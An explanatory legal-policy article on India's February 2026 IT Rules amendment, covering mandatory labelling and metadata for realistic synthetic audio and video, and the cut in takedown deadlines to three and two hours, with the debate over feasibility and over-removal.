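# India's February 2026 IT Rules amendment on synthetic content and takedown deadlines

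## Indian takedown law and the October 2025 draft

On 10 February 2026 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) amended its rules for social networks, search engines, hosts and other online services that carry users' content. Since 20 February the amendment has required platforms to label realistic synthetic audio, images and video. It also cut the deadline for removing unlawful content of any kind from 36 hours to three, and the deadline for acting on complaints about intimate imagery from 24 hours to two, according to Khaitan & Co's *Meity Notifies The IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026).

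### Safe harbour and "actual knowledge"

The amendment changes the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021 (IT Rules), which MeitY makes under the Information Technology Act, 2000. Section 79 of that Act protects intermediaries (services that store or carry other people's content) from liability for what their users post. Lawyers call this protection safe harbour.

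Safe harbour comes with conditions, which SFLC.in, an Indian digital rights group, reproduced in its comments on the October 2025 draft. The service must either only provide access to a system that carries other people's content, or not initiate a transmission, choose who receives it, or select or modify what it contains. In both cases it must also follow the central government's guidelines and exercise due diligence, which the IT Rules set out in detail. A platform that breaks those rules therefore risks losing safe harbour, and may be liable for a user's post under whatever law the post violates.

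Under Section 79(3)(b), an intermediary also loses safe harbour if it fails to remove content expeditiously after gaining "actual knowledge", or being notified by the government, that the content is being used to commit an unlawful act. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court held that such knowledge comes only from a court order or a government order, as Bar and Bench's *Twin amendments to India's IT Rules* recounts. On that reading, an ordinary complaint, such as one alleging defamation, does not give the platform actual knowledge, and the platform need not decide whether the complainant is right about the law.

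Until February 2026, Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules gave an intermediary 36 hours to remove content after a court order or government notice, here called a takedown notice. Under Rule 3(2)(b), no takedown notice was needed, and the platform had 24 hours from a victim's complaint about content that showed them nude or in a sexual act, or about impersonation, including morphed images. In October 2025 MeitY wrote a separate procedure for complaints of this kind, the *Standard Operating Procedure to curtail dissemination of Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery (NCII) content* (2025), and circulated it to other ministries and the state governments.

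### Blocking orders and takedown notices

Indian law also lets the government remove content through a blocking order under Section 69A, which differs from a takedown notice in almost every respect that matters to a platform or a user. The comparison below follows Nishith Desai Associates' *Revised framework for takedown notices to online intermediaries* and shows takedown notices as they stood before a change in November 2025.

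| | Blocking order | Takedown notice |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Section 69A of the IT Act | Section 79(3)(b) of the IT Act and Rule 3(1)(d) |
| Who issues it | The central government or an officer it specially authorises | A court, or the central or a state government or its agency |
| Grounds | Sovereignty and integrity, defence, state security, foreign relations, public order, and incitement to certain offences relating to these | Anything unlawful under any law, including defamation, contempt of court, and decency or morality |
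| Procedure for the government | Written reasons, a hearing and a later review, under rules of 2009 | None laid down |
| Cost of ignoring it | Up to seven years in prison and a fine | Loss of safe harbour |

In *Shreya Singhal*, the Supreme Court also upheld Section 69A, and according to Bar and Bench it did so only because of the safeguards in the 2009 rules. Officials who sent a takedown notice instead did not have to follow those safeguards. Nishith Desai Associates described this as a parallel mechanism that could bypass both the narrow grounds and the procedure of Section 69A.

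Whether Section 79(3)(b) can lawfully be used for takedown notices depends on what kind of provision it is. Read literally, it states when an intermediary loses its protection from liability for users' content, and gives nobody the power to order a removal. A platform confident that a post is lawful could in theory leave it up and defend it in court. Few platforms have much reason to take that risk for one user's post, so in practice a notice works much like an order. X, formerly Twitter, challenged this use of the section in the Karnataka High Court and lost in 2025, though the litigation was to continue.

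### Sahyog and the November 2025 amendment

X's challenge concerned Sahyog, an online portal through which agencies send takedown notices to platforms. The Home Ministry's Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre set it up, according to Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026). It is meant to automate notices by letting many central agencies and state governments use one system instead of each writing to each company. Bar and Bench noted that the portal at first operated under office memoranda from MeitY and the Home Ministry, without specific legislation. Storyboard18's *Only joint secretaries and DIG rank officers can issue content takedown orders* reports that officials as junior as sub-inspectors and assistant sub-inspectors in state police forces could send notices.

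Platforms complained that notices were vague and that they could not tell whether the sender had any authority. On 22 October 2025 MeitY responded with the *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025*, which replaced Rule 3(1)(d) from 15 November. Under the new rule, the officer who sends a notice must hold at least the rank of Joint Secretary, a senior civil service grade, or of Director where the government has appointed no Joint Secretary. A police officer must be specially authorised and hold at least the rank of Deputy Inspector General. An authorised agency must act through a single officer.

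A notice must now be a written "reasoned intimation" that gives the legal basis and the statutory provision, describes the unlawful act, and identifies the exact web address or other location of the content. Once a month, an officer of at least Secretary rank, the top of the civil service, reviews the government's notices to check that they are necessary, proportionate and consistent with the Act. MeitY presented these changes as safeguards in its press release *Government notifies amendments to Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, 2021* (2025). The amendment left the 36-hour takedown deadline unchanged.

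Critics instead saw the amendment as giving the Sahyog portal the legal basis it had lacked, though the text does not name the portal. Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026) describes the amendment as formalising a system with "little transparency and even fewer safeguards". The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), a digital rights group in New Delhi, objected that the reviewing Secretary belongs to the department that asked for the removal, whereas blocking orders go through hearings and a committee drawn from several ministries. As an example of abuse, the IFF cited notices from railway officials against reports and videos of a stampede at a Delhi railway station, according to Newslaundry's *Amendments to IT rules on content takedown orders set to kick in* (2025).

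Bar and Bench added that the change increased the number of censoring authorities from one central body to hundreds, since every police range has a Deputy Inspector General. That is fair as a comparison with Section 69A. In earlier practice, however, even a sub-inspector could send a notice, so the amendment reduced the number of eligible officers.

The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer, because the new rule doesn't require the government to publish a notice or anyone to tell the user whose post was removed. By October 2026, a High Court had found this omission contrary to natural justice, according to Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026). Nishith Desai Associates also found it unclear whether the monthly review could lead to a notice being withdrawn. Even if it could, a review weeks after the removal is of little use for news footage.

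### The draft on synthetic content

MeitY published a second document on 22 October 2025, this one for comment. In an explanatory note, the ministry said it was acting because people were using deepfakes and other synthetic media to spread misinformation, damage reputations, influence elections and commit financial fraud, according to Nishith Desai Associates' *Proposed rules for AI generated content amid deepfake concerns*. The ministry said it wanted users to know what they were looking at and be able to trace it, while leaving room for innovation, according to Daily Excelsior's *Govt Proposes Tweaks In IT Rules; Moots Labelling, Markers For AI-Generated Content*.

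MeitY's draft, the *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025), had the same title as the amendment the ministry had just notified. It defined "synthetically generated information" as information that someone creates or alters "artificially or algorithmically" with a computer, so that it "reasonably appears to be authentic or true". The definition did not require deceit or harm. It also was not limited to sound and pictures, so it could cover text that a writer had tidied up with an AI tool.

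Two further clauses fitted synthetic content into the existing law. One provided that references in the IT Rules to information used to commit an unlawful act include synthetic content. The other assured intermediaries that they would not lose safe harbour for removing content, whether on their own initiative or after a complaint. This assurance was needed because Section 79 withholds protection from some services that "select or modify" what they carry, and taking a post down might look like selection. The old Rule 3(1)(d) had contained a similar assurance, which MeitY left out of the November version.

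One of the draft's main new duties applied to any intermediary offering a tool that can make or alter synthetic content. The intermediary would have to mark everything the tool produced with a prominent label or "permanent unique metadata or identifier", and could not let users remove it. The mark would have to be visible or audible and show that the content came from that intermediary's tool. It would have to cover at least 10% of the surface area of a visual display, or run through the first 10% of an audio clip.

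On a 1920 by 1080 pixel image, the label would need to cover 207,360 of the 2,073,600 pixels. That is a strip 108 pixels high across the full width, or a square about 455 pixels on each side, which is more than two fifths of the image's height. A 60-second audio clip would open with six seconds of disclosure, and a ten-minute clip with one minute. For video, the draft specified the label's area but not how long it had to stay on screen.

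Before displaying any upload, large platforms (social media services with more than five million registered users in India) would also have to ask the user whether the content was synthetic, check the answer by "reasonable and appropriate technical measures", and label the content if either the answer or the check showed that it was. The draft set no minimum size for this label; its 10% rule applied to the tools that made the content. A platform that "knowingly permitted, promoted, or failed to act upon" synthetic content in breach of the rules would fail its due diligence and could lose safe harbour. The draft set no penalty for users who lied.

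### The consultation

MeitY asked for comments by 6 November 2025 and later extended the deadline to 13 November, Storyboard18 reported. The extension brought the comment period to 22 days, but India's Pre-Legislative Consultation Policy of 2014 calls for at least 30, as Bar and Bench pointed out.

Industry and civil society broadly agreed, above all that the definition was too wide. Aryan (2025), in *AI content norms unimplementable*, reported objections from the Internet and Mobile Association of India, which spoke for social media companies and other intermediaries. The association argued that the definition would cover a colour-corrected photograph, which looks authentic but misleads nobody. The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2025), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI, made the same point about cropping, video compression and text summaries, and wanted the definition limited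 to content meant or likely to mislead or cause harm. The human rights organisation WITNESS (2025) proposed a similar test, with exemptions for satire, journalism and accessibility tools. The Data Security Council of India (DSCI) preferred tiers of risk, with the heaviest duties for realistic impersonation, financial fraud, election manipulation and sexual imagery.

The 10% label was also unpopular. BSA pointed out that the text appeared to offer a choice between a label and metadata, but required whichever one was used to be visible. Since metadata is hidden inside a file, only the label could meet that requirement, and BSA added that basic editing software can remove a visible label. Both BSA and WITNESS favoured C2PA, an open technical standard for attaching a tamper-evident record of how a file was made. They disagreed about who should carry the duty. BSA wanted it to fall on the companies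 that use AI tools to serve the public and not on the upstream developers, many of which are BSA members, while WITNESS wanted developers to share it.

IFF objected that forcing creators to put a disclaimer on their work is compelled speech and that determined bad actors would not comply anyway, according to the summary in CADE's *IFF issues initial statement on India's draft information technology amendment rules, 2025*. IT for Change (2025) argued instead that labels and declarations would do too little about content that goes viral.

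The duty to verify uploads raised the most serious legal difficulty. WITNESS, which runs a rapid response service for suspected deepfakes, reported that detection tools give inconsistent results, including both false positives and false negatives. They also cannot tell a harmless use of AI from a deceptive one. DSCI argued that checking posts before publication amounts to pre-screening and may conflict with *Shreya Singhal*, under which a platform's knowledge comes from an order and not from its own searches. The word "knowingly" in the draft gave platforms some protection. But Nishith Desai Associates asked whether a platform becomes "aware" that a post is synthetic when a user first reports it or only once the platform has confirmed the report. The draft did not say, so a cautious platform would probably act on the first report.

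SFLC.in doubted that the rules could apply to AI companies, because an intermediary handles content on behalf of others, while a chatbot such as ChatGPT generates its own. If such services are not intermediaries, the IT Rules do not bind them, and only Parliament could change that, by amending the Act. The objection is strongest for stand-alone generators, since a social network with a built-in image generator is still an intermediary for the posts it hosts.

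MeitY responded to the first two complaints by narrowing the definition and dropping the 10% figure in the final text. It had received no comments on removal deadlines because it had not asked for any. The draft contained no clause on these deadlines, so it left in place the 36 hours that MeitY had restated in the other amendment on the same day, and the 24 hours for complaints about intimate imagery. ThePrint's *36-hr takedown window cut to 3 hrs* (2026) nevertheless refers to a 36-hour window "proposed in the draft".

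An Election Commission advisory of 24 October set a three-hour takedown limit for political parties, candidates and their campaign managers. It covered unlawful synthetic campaign material that misrepresented a person without their consent. SFLC.in praised the advisory as a stronger framework than MeitY's draft. Nothing in the draft indicated that platforms would face the same limit for every kind of unlawful content less than four months later.

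## What the final rules require for synthetic content

MeitY published the final amendment in the official gazette as notification G.S.R. 120(E). On 26 February 2026, six days after the amendment took effect, the ministry corrected two clauses about offences that platforms must report to the authorities. The clauses had cited the Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita, India's code of criminal procedure, as the source of these offences. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026) added the penal code, the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, and did not change the duties on synthetic content.

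The ministry also published an FAQ, condensed in MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*. The FAQ contains most of the available examples of what the rules cover. But MeitY states there that the FAQ is not a legal document and does not amend the rules, so a court may not agree with a platform that relies on its examples.

### What counts as synthetic

The gazette text sets four conditions for content to count as synthetic. It must be audio, visual or both. Someone must have created or altered it "artificially or algorithmically" with a computer. It must appear "real, authentic or true". It must also show a person or event in a way that viewers or listeners are likely to find "indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event". The October 2025 draft did not require content to pass for a real person or event.

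The definition does not mention AI, so a composite made by hand in an image editor can qualify as easily as a generator's output. The person shown need not exist. MeitY's examples include a realistic virtual human, a cloned voice, a realistic reconstruction of an event, and a picture of someone at an event that never happened. A synthetic photograph of a pair of shoes seems to fall outside the definition because it shows neither a person nor an event. But *AI And Accountability* (Viswanath, 2026) lists shopping sites with AI-generated product images among the services affected, which is hard to reconcile with the wording unless those images also show people.

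As in the draft, the definition requires neither deceit nor harm. Viswanath, a lawyer at the firm CMS IndusLaw, called it a catch-all and would have preferred categories based on intent and likely harm. AMCHAM India's *Trust, Traceability and Transparency* (2026), from the chamber that represents American companies in India, points out that a fake that convinces some audiences will not convince others. The rules don't specify whose perception counts.

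Three exclusions, all absent from the draft, remove much of the ordinary editing that had worried industry:

- Routine or good-faith editing, such as colour adjustment, noise reduction or compression, if it does not materially alter or misrepresent the substance, context or meaning of the original.
- Routine or good-faith preparation of documents, presentations, teaching materials and research outputs, including illustrative or hypothetical content, if it does not produce a false document or false electronic record.
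- Use of a computer solely to improve accessibility, clarity, quality, translation, description or searchability, if it does not generate or alter any material part of the original.

The FAQ puts easy cases, such as subtitles and blurred number plates, outside the definition. AMCHAM India points to harder ones, such as video upscalers and style-transfer tools, which combine technical enhancement with newly generated detail. AI dubbing is also hard to classify. It is a form of translation, but a dub in the speaker's own cloned voice consists of speech the speaker never uttered, which looks like generating a material part.

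The definition of synthetic content covers only audio and visual material, and the FAQ confirms that it excludes text on its own, according to Nishith Desai Associates' *AI-Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes*. An AI-written article can still be unlawful under another law, in which case a platform must treat it like any other unlawful post.

### Blocking, labels and metadata

Most of the new duties are in Rule 3(3). MeitY narrowed the range of content covered by the draft, but extended the rule beyond services with tools for making synthetic content to those that "may enable, permit, or facilitate" its publication or sharing. Nishith Desai Associates concluded that the broader wording could bring in messaging apps, listing sites and cloud storage, and Viswanath added workplace tools such as Slack and Microsoft Teams.

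It is still unclear whether the rule binds a stand-alone AI generator, a question SFLC.in raised about the draft. According to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), the government told Parliament in July 2026 that a generative AI service may or may not be an intermediary, depending on its nature and functions. This leaves each company to classify itself until a court rules.

A service under Rule 3(3) must use "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" to stop users from making or sharing synthetic content that breaks any law. The rule lists four categories in particular:

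- Child sexual abuse material, intimate imagery without consent, and content that is obscene, sexually explicit, vulgar, indecent or invasive of privacy.
- False documents and false electronic records.
- Content about preparing or obtaining explosives, arms or ammunition.
- False depictions of a real person's identity, voice, conduct or statements, or of a real-world event, in a manner likely to deceive.

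Some of these terms are very broad. The text leaves open whether a service must block a picture that is merely "vulgar" and breaks no other law. The category of false documents is too narrow to cover a forged official letter, because it applies only to synthetic content as defined, which must show a person or event. According to Nishith Desai Associates, the FAQ still treats fake letters and certificates as blocked content. Forgery may well be a separate crime, but the FAQ can't extend the duty to prevent it beyond what the gazette text supports.

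Viswanath expects services to filter users' prompts, scan the results and send borderline cases to human reviewers. On this view, a service that only rewrites its terms of use or blocks a list of keywords may not comply. Before the amendment, platforms mostly published their policies and removed content after a notice or complaint. Now they must also build controls that work before anyone complains.

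Synthetic content outside the blocked categories is allowed, but the service must label it. A visual label must be "easily noticeable and adequately perceivable". The service must start audio with a prominent audible disclosure. People must be able to tell immediately from the label that the content is synthetic.

The service must also embed permanent metadata or another technical record of origin, with a unique identifier, "to the extent technically feasible". This record should identify the intermediary's system that made or altered the content. An image generator can add this record to its own output, but it is less clear what a cloud storage service should embed in a video that a customer made elsewhere.

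The service must not let users change, hide or remove the label or metadata. MeitY cites a "remove watermark" button and an option to export without metadata as examples of forbidden features. Viswanath notes that this restricts what the service may offer but does not stop a user from stripping the metadata with other software.

A service that learns of unlabelled synthetic content must take "expeditious and appropriate action" under Rule 3(1)(cb). This can include removing the post, suspending the account, and disclosing the user's identity to a victim where the law allows it. The clause refers to the provision on labels and metadata, although Nishith Desai Associates described it as dealing with the blocked categories. A user could therefore lose their account over a missing label, though the word "appropriate" allows the service to just add the label instead.

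Every intermediary must also remind users at least once every three months, instead of once a year, that it can remove content and suspend accounts and that they may face penalties for unlawful posts. Services under Rule 3(3) must add a warning about unlawful synthetic content. Viswanath thinks a pop-up or an email would be enough. AMCHAM India asked how a platform could prove that it had informed anonymous or logged-out visitors.

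### Declarations and "knowingly"

Rule 4(1A) keeps the draft's further duty for large platforms. Before publishing an upload, they must ask the user whether it is synthetic, check the answer, and label the content if necessary. The FAQ suggests asking a simple yes-or-no question and checking the answer against metadata and detection signals. Viswanath proposed adding "I am not sure" as a third option, since people often repost videos whose origin they don't know.

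The rule also keeps the draft's clause under which a large platform can lose safe harbour for knowingly permitting or ignoring synthetic content that breaks the rules. If a user uploads a realistic fake video and declares it genuine, and the platform's detector misses it, the platform has not knowingly permitted it as long as the checks were reasonable. But if another user reports the video, a moderator confirms it is synthetic, and the platform leaves it up without a label, the platform has knowingly failed to act and can lose safe harbour.

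Many real cases will fall between these two. A detector may put the chance that a video is synthetic at 60%, or a user's report may sit unread in a queue. Nishith Desai Associates pointed out that the final rules do not define what degree of knowledge is required, or settle whether accidentally failing to detect something could endanger safe harbour. An official explanation attached to the rule only partly helps. It limits the platform's responsibility to "reasonable and proportionate" measures, but extends it to ensuring that no synthetic content goes out without a declaration or label, which no existing detector can do.

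A platform can breach some of the rules without knowing about individual posts. For example, it would break Rule 4(1A) if it never asked users for declarations.

The severity of the penalty also depends on which law, if any, the post violates. Losing safe harbour could be serious if the post is a deepfake used in a fraud. An unlabelled but harmless synthetic holiday video may violate no other law, so losing protection for that post would have little effect on the platform. The risk would be much greater if a court held that a platform with poor labelling had lost its protection more generally.

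### From 10% to "prominently"

| | October 2025 draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Any information, possibly including text, that someone makes or alters by computer and that reasonably appears authentic or true | Audio or visual content only, which must also pass for a real person or event |
| Exclusions | None | Good-faith editing; documents, teaching and research material; accessibility and quality improvements |
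| Services with labelling duties | Those with tools for making or altering synthetic content, and large platforms | Also those that enable its publication or sharing |
| Label size | At least 10% of the visual area or the first 10% of an audio clip | No figure; the label must be prominent |
| Metadata | An alternative to the label, though it also had to be visible or audible | Required as well as the label, where technically feasible |
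| Declarations | Large platforms ask users, check the answers and label | Essentially unchanged |

The gazette text sets no numerical size or length for labels, though some summaries of the final rules still give the 10% figure. Dropping that figure allows far less intrusive labels. A generator can put a small badge in the corner of an image, and a long audio clip can open with a short announcement. The service can also adapt the label to a phone screen or a thumbnail.

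The rules leave it unclear what kind of label is enough. They set no minimum size, contrast or position and do not specify the language, so in practice each platform sets its own standard until MeitY or a court objects. According to Viswanath, the FAQ accepts a watermark, a badge or icon beside the content, or a clear announcement before a clip. A label that users can see only after opening a "more info" tab would probably fail. AMCHAM India advised platforms to record the reasons for their designs in case they need to defend them.

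The rules also don't specify how long a label must stay on screen during a video. In April 2026, MeitY proposed replacing "prominent visibility" with "continuous and clearly visible display" of the label throughout the content, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Govt Proposes Stricter AI Norms*. ThePrint explained that a watermark in the opening seconds would no longer be enough. The proposal would make it harder to remove the label by trimming a video, but it concerns only visual displays, so anyone could still cut the announcement from the start of an audio clip.

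MeitY added this proposal to a wider package it had published on 30 March, the *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Second Amendment Rules* (2026), and extended the comment period to 7 May. The package still appeared to be pending in late August. According to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026), an official said then that the ministry might separately notify another part of the package, which would require intermediaries to follow MeitY's clarifications, advisories and guidelines. That could affect labels too, since it might give documents like the FAQ the legal force they now lack.

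### Four cases

A colour-corrected photograph of a real person or event has been altered by computer, but the exclusion for good-faith editing covers it as long as its meaning stays the same. Viswanath contrasted a celebrity photograph with slightly adjusted lighting, which needs no label, with one in which automated tools have changed the person's features so much that the picture misleads. The second could count as synthetic.

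A realistic cloned voice is synthetic content even without any picture, and is one of the FAQ's examples. The platform's duty depends on how the clone is used. If a fraudster uses it to make a company director appear to order a payment, the clip falsely depicts a person's statements in a way likely to deceive, and the platform must try to block it. If an author has a clone of their own voice read an audiobook, the platform can allow it but must add an announcement and metadata, even though the author consented.

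A face swap in a satirical video is much harder to classify, because the rules contain no exemption for satire, although WITNESS had asked for one. The definition doesn't cover a swap so crude that nobody would take it for real. It does cover a seamless swap, and the platform must then decide whether the video is likely to deceive. If so, it must block the video; if not, it must label it. A label might prevent the deception, but the rules contain no provision exempting labelled videos from blocking.

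Nishith Desai Associates considered satire a grey area for this reason. In JSA's *India's deepfake rules tighten platform liability*, Probir Roy Chowdhury, a partner at the law firm, said that satire often differs from malicious disinformation in context and intent, which platforms struggle to judge at scale. A platform gains little from one satirical video and risks its safe harbour by misjudging it. Satire that works by looking real is therefore among the lawful content most at risk from the new rules.

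An obvious cartoon falls outside the definition even if AI generated every frame, since nobody would mistake it for a real person or event. It needs no label, though it could still be defamatory and draw a takedown notice. It would need a label if it included a convincing clone of a politician's voice, because the soundtrack meets the definition on its own.

### Early reactions and compliance

Lawyers and industry largely welcomed the narrower definition and the end of the 10% rule. Most of their remaining doubts were about whether platforms can verify what users tell them. AMCHAM India wrote that detection and metadata tools are still maturing and that most intermediaries lack the capacity to check users' posts. Viswanath gave the example of influencers' beauty filters, which might count as synthetic content or as mere enhancement, and said automated systems may not classify them consistently.

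Metadata helps only while it stays attached to the file. A screenshot or screen recording creates a new file without the original metadata, and a service may discard metadata when it compresses an upload. When someone posts the copy on another platform, that platform has to rely on what the user says and on a detector that may be wrong. Viswanath suggested accepting only file formats that can carry metadata, but conceded that this may be impractical for the largest platforms. This restriction also wouldn't stop someone from uploading a screenshot saved in an accepted format.

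A cautious platform may label anything doubtful, and Nishith Desai Associates warned that users would then stop noticing labels. The amendment also encourages caution by keeping the assurance that intermediaries do not lose safe harbour for removing content under the rules, including by automated means. Removing too much therefore carries little legal risk for a platform, which may face much more for leaving something up. AMCHAM India wanted a further assurance that platforms making a good-faith effort would keep safe harbour when their tools miss something.

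AMCHAM India also asked what platforms should do about synthetic content posted before 20 February. Platforms must obtain declarations before publication, so that duty does not seem to apply to old posts, but the labelling duty in Rule 3(3) has no such limit.

The government has not answered these objections in detail. It has approved 13 projects on responsible AI for deepfake detection, including one to detect cloned voices in real time, according to IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules, Trains 11 Lakh in Cyber Safety* (2026). Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026) reports that the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, told the lower house of Parliament in August 2026 that platforms must ensure clear labels and traceable metadata. By approving research projects, the government indirectly admits that detection needs work, but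 platforms have had to verify declarations with existing tools since February.

There is little public evidence of how far platforms have complied. Some of the technology was already in use. Viswanath noted that OpenAI, Adobe and Microsoft attach C2PA records to images from their tools, and that Google DeepMind has an invisible watermark called SynthID. These systems can help with the metadata duty, but an invisible mark does not satisfy the duty to label prominently. Their use is also not evidence that social networks are asking Indian users for declarations and checking the answers.

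At a closed meeting on 25 February, five days after the rules took effect, the ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, told platforms that they should have started changing their products when the draft came out in October. In response, MediaNama (2026), an Indian technology policy publication, filed a freedom of information request asking whether the ministry had ever told platforms to do so. Krishnan's argument is reasonable for user declarations, which hardly changed between the draft and the final text, but weak for labels, because a company that followed the draft would have built a 10% label that the ministry then dropped.

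## The three-hour and two-hour deadlines and the first reactions

Companies had no draft of the removal deadlines to prepare from. The amendment shortened four time limits in Rule 3 of the IT Rules. The table is based on the gazette notification from MeitY (2026).

| Rule | What starts the clock | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3(1)(d) | A court order or authorised government notice to remove unlawful content | 36 hours | 3 hours |
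| 3(2)(b) | A complaint, by the person shown or someone acting for them, about nudity, a sexual act or impersonation, including morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| 3(2)(a)(i), first proviso | A request to remove certain kinds of content that Rule 3(1)(b) forbids users to post | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| 3(2)(a)(i) | Other complaints to the platform | 15 days | 7 days |

Most news coverage was about the three-hour limit, but the gazette text also cuts a 72-hour limit to 36 hours. MeitY restates this in its FAQ.

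The three-hour limit covers all unlawful content, so a court or an authorised officer can use it against a genuine video or a written post as well as a deepfake. Kahaan Mehta of the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, an Indian think tank, pointed out in ThePrint's *3 hrs to take down content* (2026) that the text does not expressly confine the limit to deepfakes. The limit also applies to every intermediary, large or small.

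The deadline for removing the same image can depend on who objects to it. If a woman reports a fake nude of herself, the platform has two hours. If a senior police officer sends a notice about the same picture, the platform has three hours. If a stranger reports it, the platform probably has 36 hours, because Rule 3(1)(b) forbids obscene material.

Victims can complain within the app or to the platform's grievance officer, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office. They can also go to a One Stop Centre, which offers legal support and counselling and can help them report the content to the national cybercrime portal.

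Some early accounts confused the two limits. IFF's first statement, reprinted in NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users* (2026), applied the two-hour limit to orders of the Grievance Appellate Committees, which hear users' appeals against platforms. In August 2026, after MeitY restated both limits in press releases, several outlets reported them as new. *Old Rule New Amnesia* (2026), on the law blog SpicyIP, pointed out that both had been in force since February.

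### A notice on a Saturday night

A platform that receives a notice at 23:00 on a Saturday must remove the content by 02:00 on Sunday. Under the old rule it would have had until 11:00 on Monday, so staff returning after the weekend could still read the notice and consult a lawyer. The new three-hour limit makes no allowance for nights or weekends. MeitY counts the hours the same way in its FAQ, giving the example of a platform that receives a notice at 11:00 and must comply by 14:00.

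In those three hours, the platform has to confirm that the notice is genuine and that the sender is authorized to issue it. It should check that the notice gives the legal basis and the content's exact address, as the rule has required since November 2025, and then remove the content or disable access to it. To determine whether the content is unlawful, someone must also read or watch it, perhaps in a regional language, and ask a lawyer. The rule does not require this legal assessment, so it is the easiest step to skip.

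A platform that misses the deadline risks losing safe harbour, but it is not automatically fined. SpicyIP stresses that safe harbour is a defence a company raises in court, and that the government cannot simply withdraw it.

The government can pressure a company well before a case reaches court. In January 2026 it sent X a formal notice about sexualised images of women and minors that users had made with Grok, X's built-in chatbot. The government demanded immediate removal and a report within 72 hours, and warned that X could lose safe harbour, according to ThePrint. X blocked about 3,500 pieces of content and deleted more than 600 accounts.

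### Who may send notices

The February amendment kept the minimum ranks that MeitY had introduced in November 2025 but made two smaller changes. An officer's authorisation must now be in a written order, so platforms have a specific document to ask for. A police force may also have more than one authorised officer, as long as each holds the required rank. This allows a large force to send more notices and to have someone available to sign them at night.

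Ministries apply the rule by naming their own officers. In May 2026 the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting (2026) authorised its Joint Secretary for films to send notices under the film piracy provision of the Cinematograph Act, 1952. This did not change the IT Rules, and a Joint Secretary was already senior enough to send notices. But when that officer sends a notice, a platform has to remove a pirated film as quickly as it would have to remove a deepfake.

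### The government's case for speed

The government gave no reason for the shorter limit when it announced the rules, according to *India tightens grip on social media with new three-hour takedown rule* (2026), a Reuters report published by Aaj TV. Abhishek Singh, an additional secretary at MeitY, later explained to ThePrint that if a platform removes content like Grok's after 36 hours, "the damage is done", because nobody can undo the harassment or the loss of reputation.

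Singh also argued that platforms could act faster than the rules require. He cited copyright enforcement, in which automated systems need only minutes, and no complaint, to take down a clip of the cricketer Virat Kohli scoring a century. According to the news site SabrangIndia, which cited the newspaper Mint, the government also said that official requests make up a small proportion of all removals. One industry expert agreed with Singh that three hours was "doable", telling ThePrint that platforms already meet similar deadlines from the Election Commission during elections.

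The argument about harm is strong for intimate imagery. But victims can use the two-hour limit without waiting for an official, so the Grok images support that limit better than the three-hour one. The three-hour limit also runs from the notice, not the upload, and the amendment sets no deadline for officials, who may send a notice days after a video has spread. Rohit Kumar of The Quantum Hub, a policy consultancy, told ThePrint that removing a single link does little for a person's reputation by then, and proposed limiting how far such content can spread.

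Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, described the amendment in the Hindustan Times as a move from "reactive moderation to ex ante governance", according to Supreme Court Observer's *Tick, tock, takedown*. That fairly describes the duty to block unlawful synthetic content before anyone posts it, but not the removal deadlines, which start only after a notice or complaint.

Singh's copyright comparison is only partly convincing. A rights holder can give the platform a reference copy, which software uses to search for matches. No such copy exists for a new post that may be defamatory. But a takedown notice already includes the post's address, so the platform can remove the post in seconds. The main disagreement is over whether the platform should have time to question the notice before obeying it.

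### Feasibility

Broadband India Forum is an industry association whose patron members include Meta and Google. Its president, T.V. Ramachandran, told ThePrint that acting within two to three hours "may not be feasible" because requests go through several internal checks and need approval from different departments. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, said at the India AI Impact Summit in February that three hours would be "really challenging" operationally, according to TelecomLive's *Meta calls three-hour takedown deadline unrealistic*. Meta nevertheless said it would comply with Indian law.

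Akash Karmakar, a partner at the law firm Panag & Babu, went further in the Reuters report, calling removal within three hours "practically impossible" and saying the limit assumed "no application of mind". The first claim is hard to reconcile with what platforms do during elections, but elections end and companies can hire extra staff for them, while the new limit applies all year and to notices from many more authorities. Aaj TV reported that Meta alone restricted more than 28,000 pieces of content in India after government requests in the first half of 2025, which is about 155 a day. A company could easily remove that many posts but would struggle to have a lawyer examine each one within three hours.

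Some in the industry informally proposed a "stop the clock" compromise, which ThePrint compared to mechanisms in parts of Europe. The platform would restrict the content temporarily, review it fully and give the authorities time to answer its questions. This would deal quickly with the worst content and let the platform restore posts that turned out to be lawful. It would help news and political comment less, because a report restored after two days has lost most of its audience. The final rules contain no such mechanism.

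To meet the deadlines, a service needs someone on duty at all hours, which takes at least five employees on 40-hour weeks, before holidays and sick leave. A large platform already has such a team, but a small forum would need one even if it received a single notice a year. Mehta said the consequences for smaller companies were unclear, and SpicyIP warned that the deadlines could keep new services out of the market. The cheapest option for a small company is to remove whatever a notice names without reading it.

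### Over-removal

IFF predicted the same result for platforms generally. It said the deadlines "eliminate any meaningful human review" and push companies towards removing too much content automatically. Prateek Waghre of the Tech Global Institute, a non-profit, told ThePrint that platforms would comply immediately even in borderline or contested cases, because the liability is so severe. CCIA, an American technology trade association, made a similar prediction in *India’s 2026 AI- and Content-Related Amendments to IT Rules* (2026). Mehta doubted that the automated tools on mainstream platforms understand Indian languages and contexts well enough to judge what is lawful in India.

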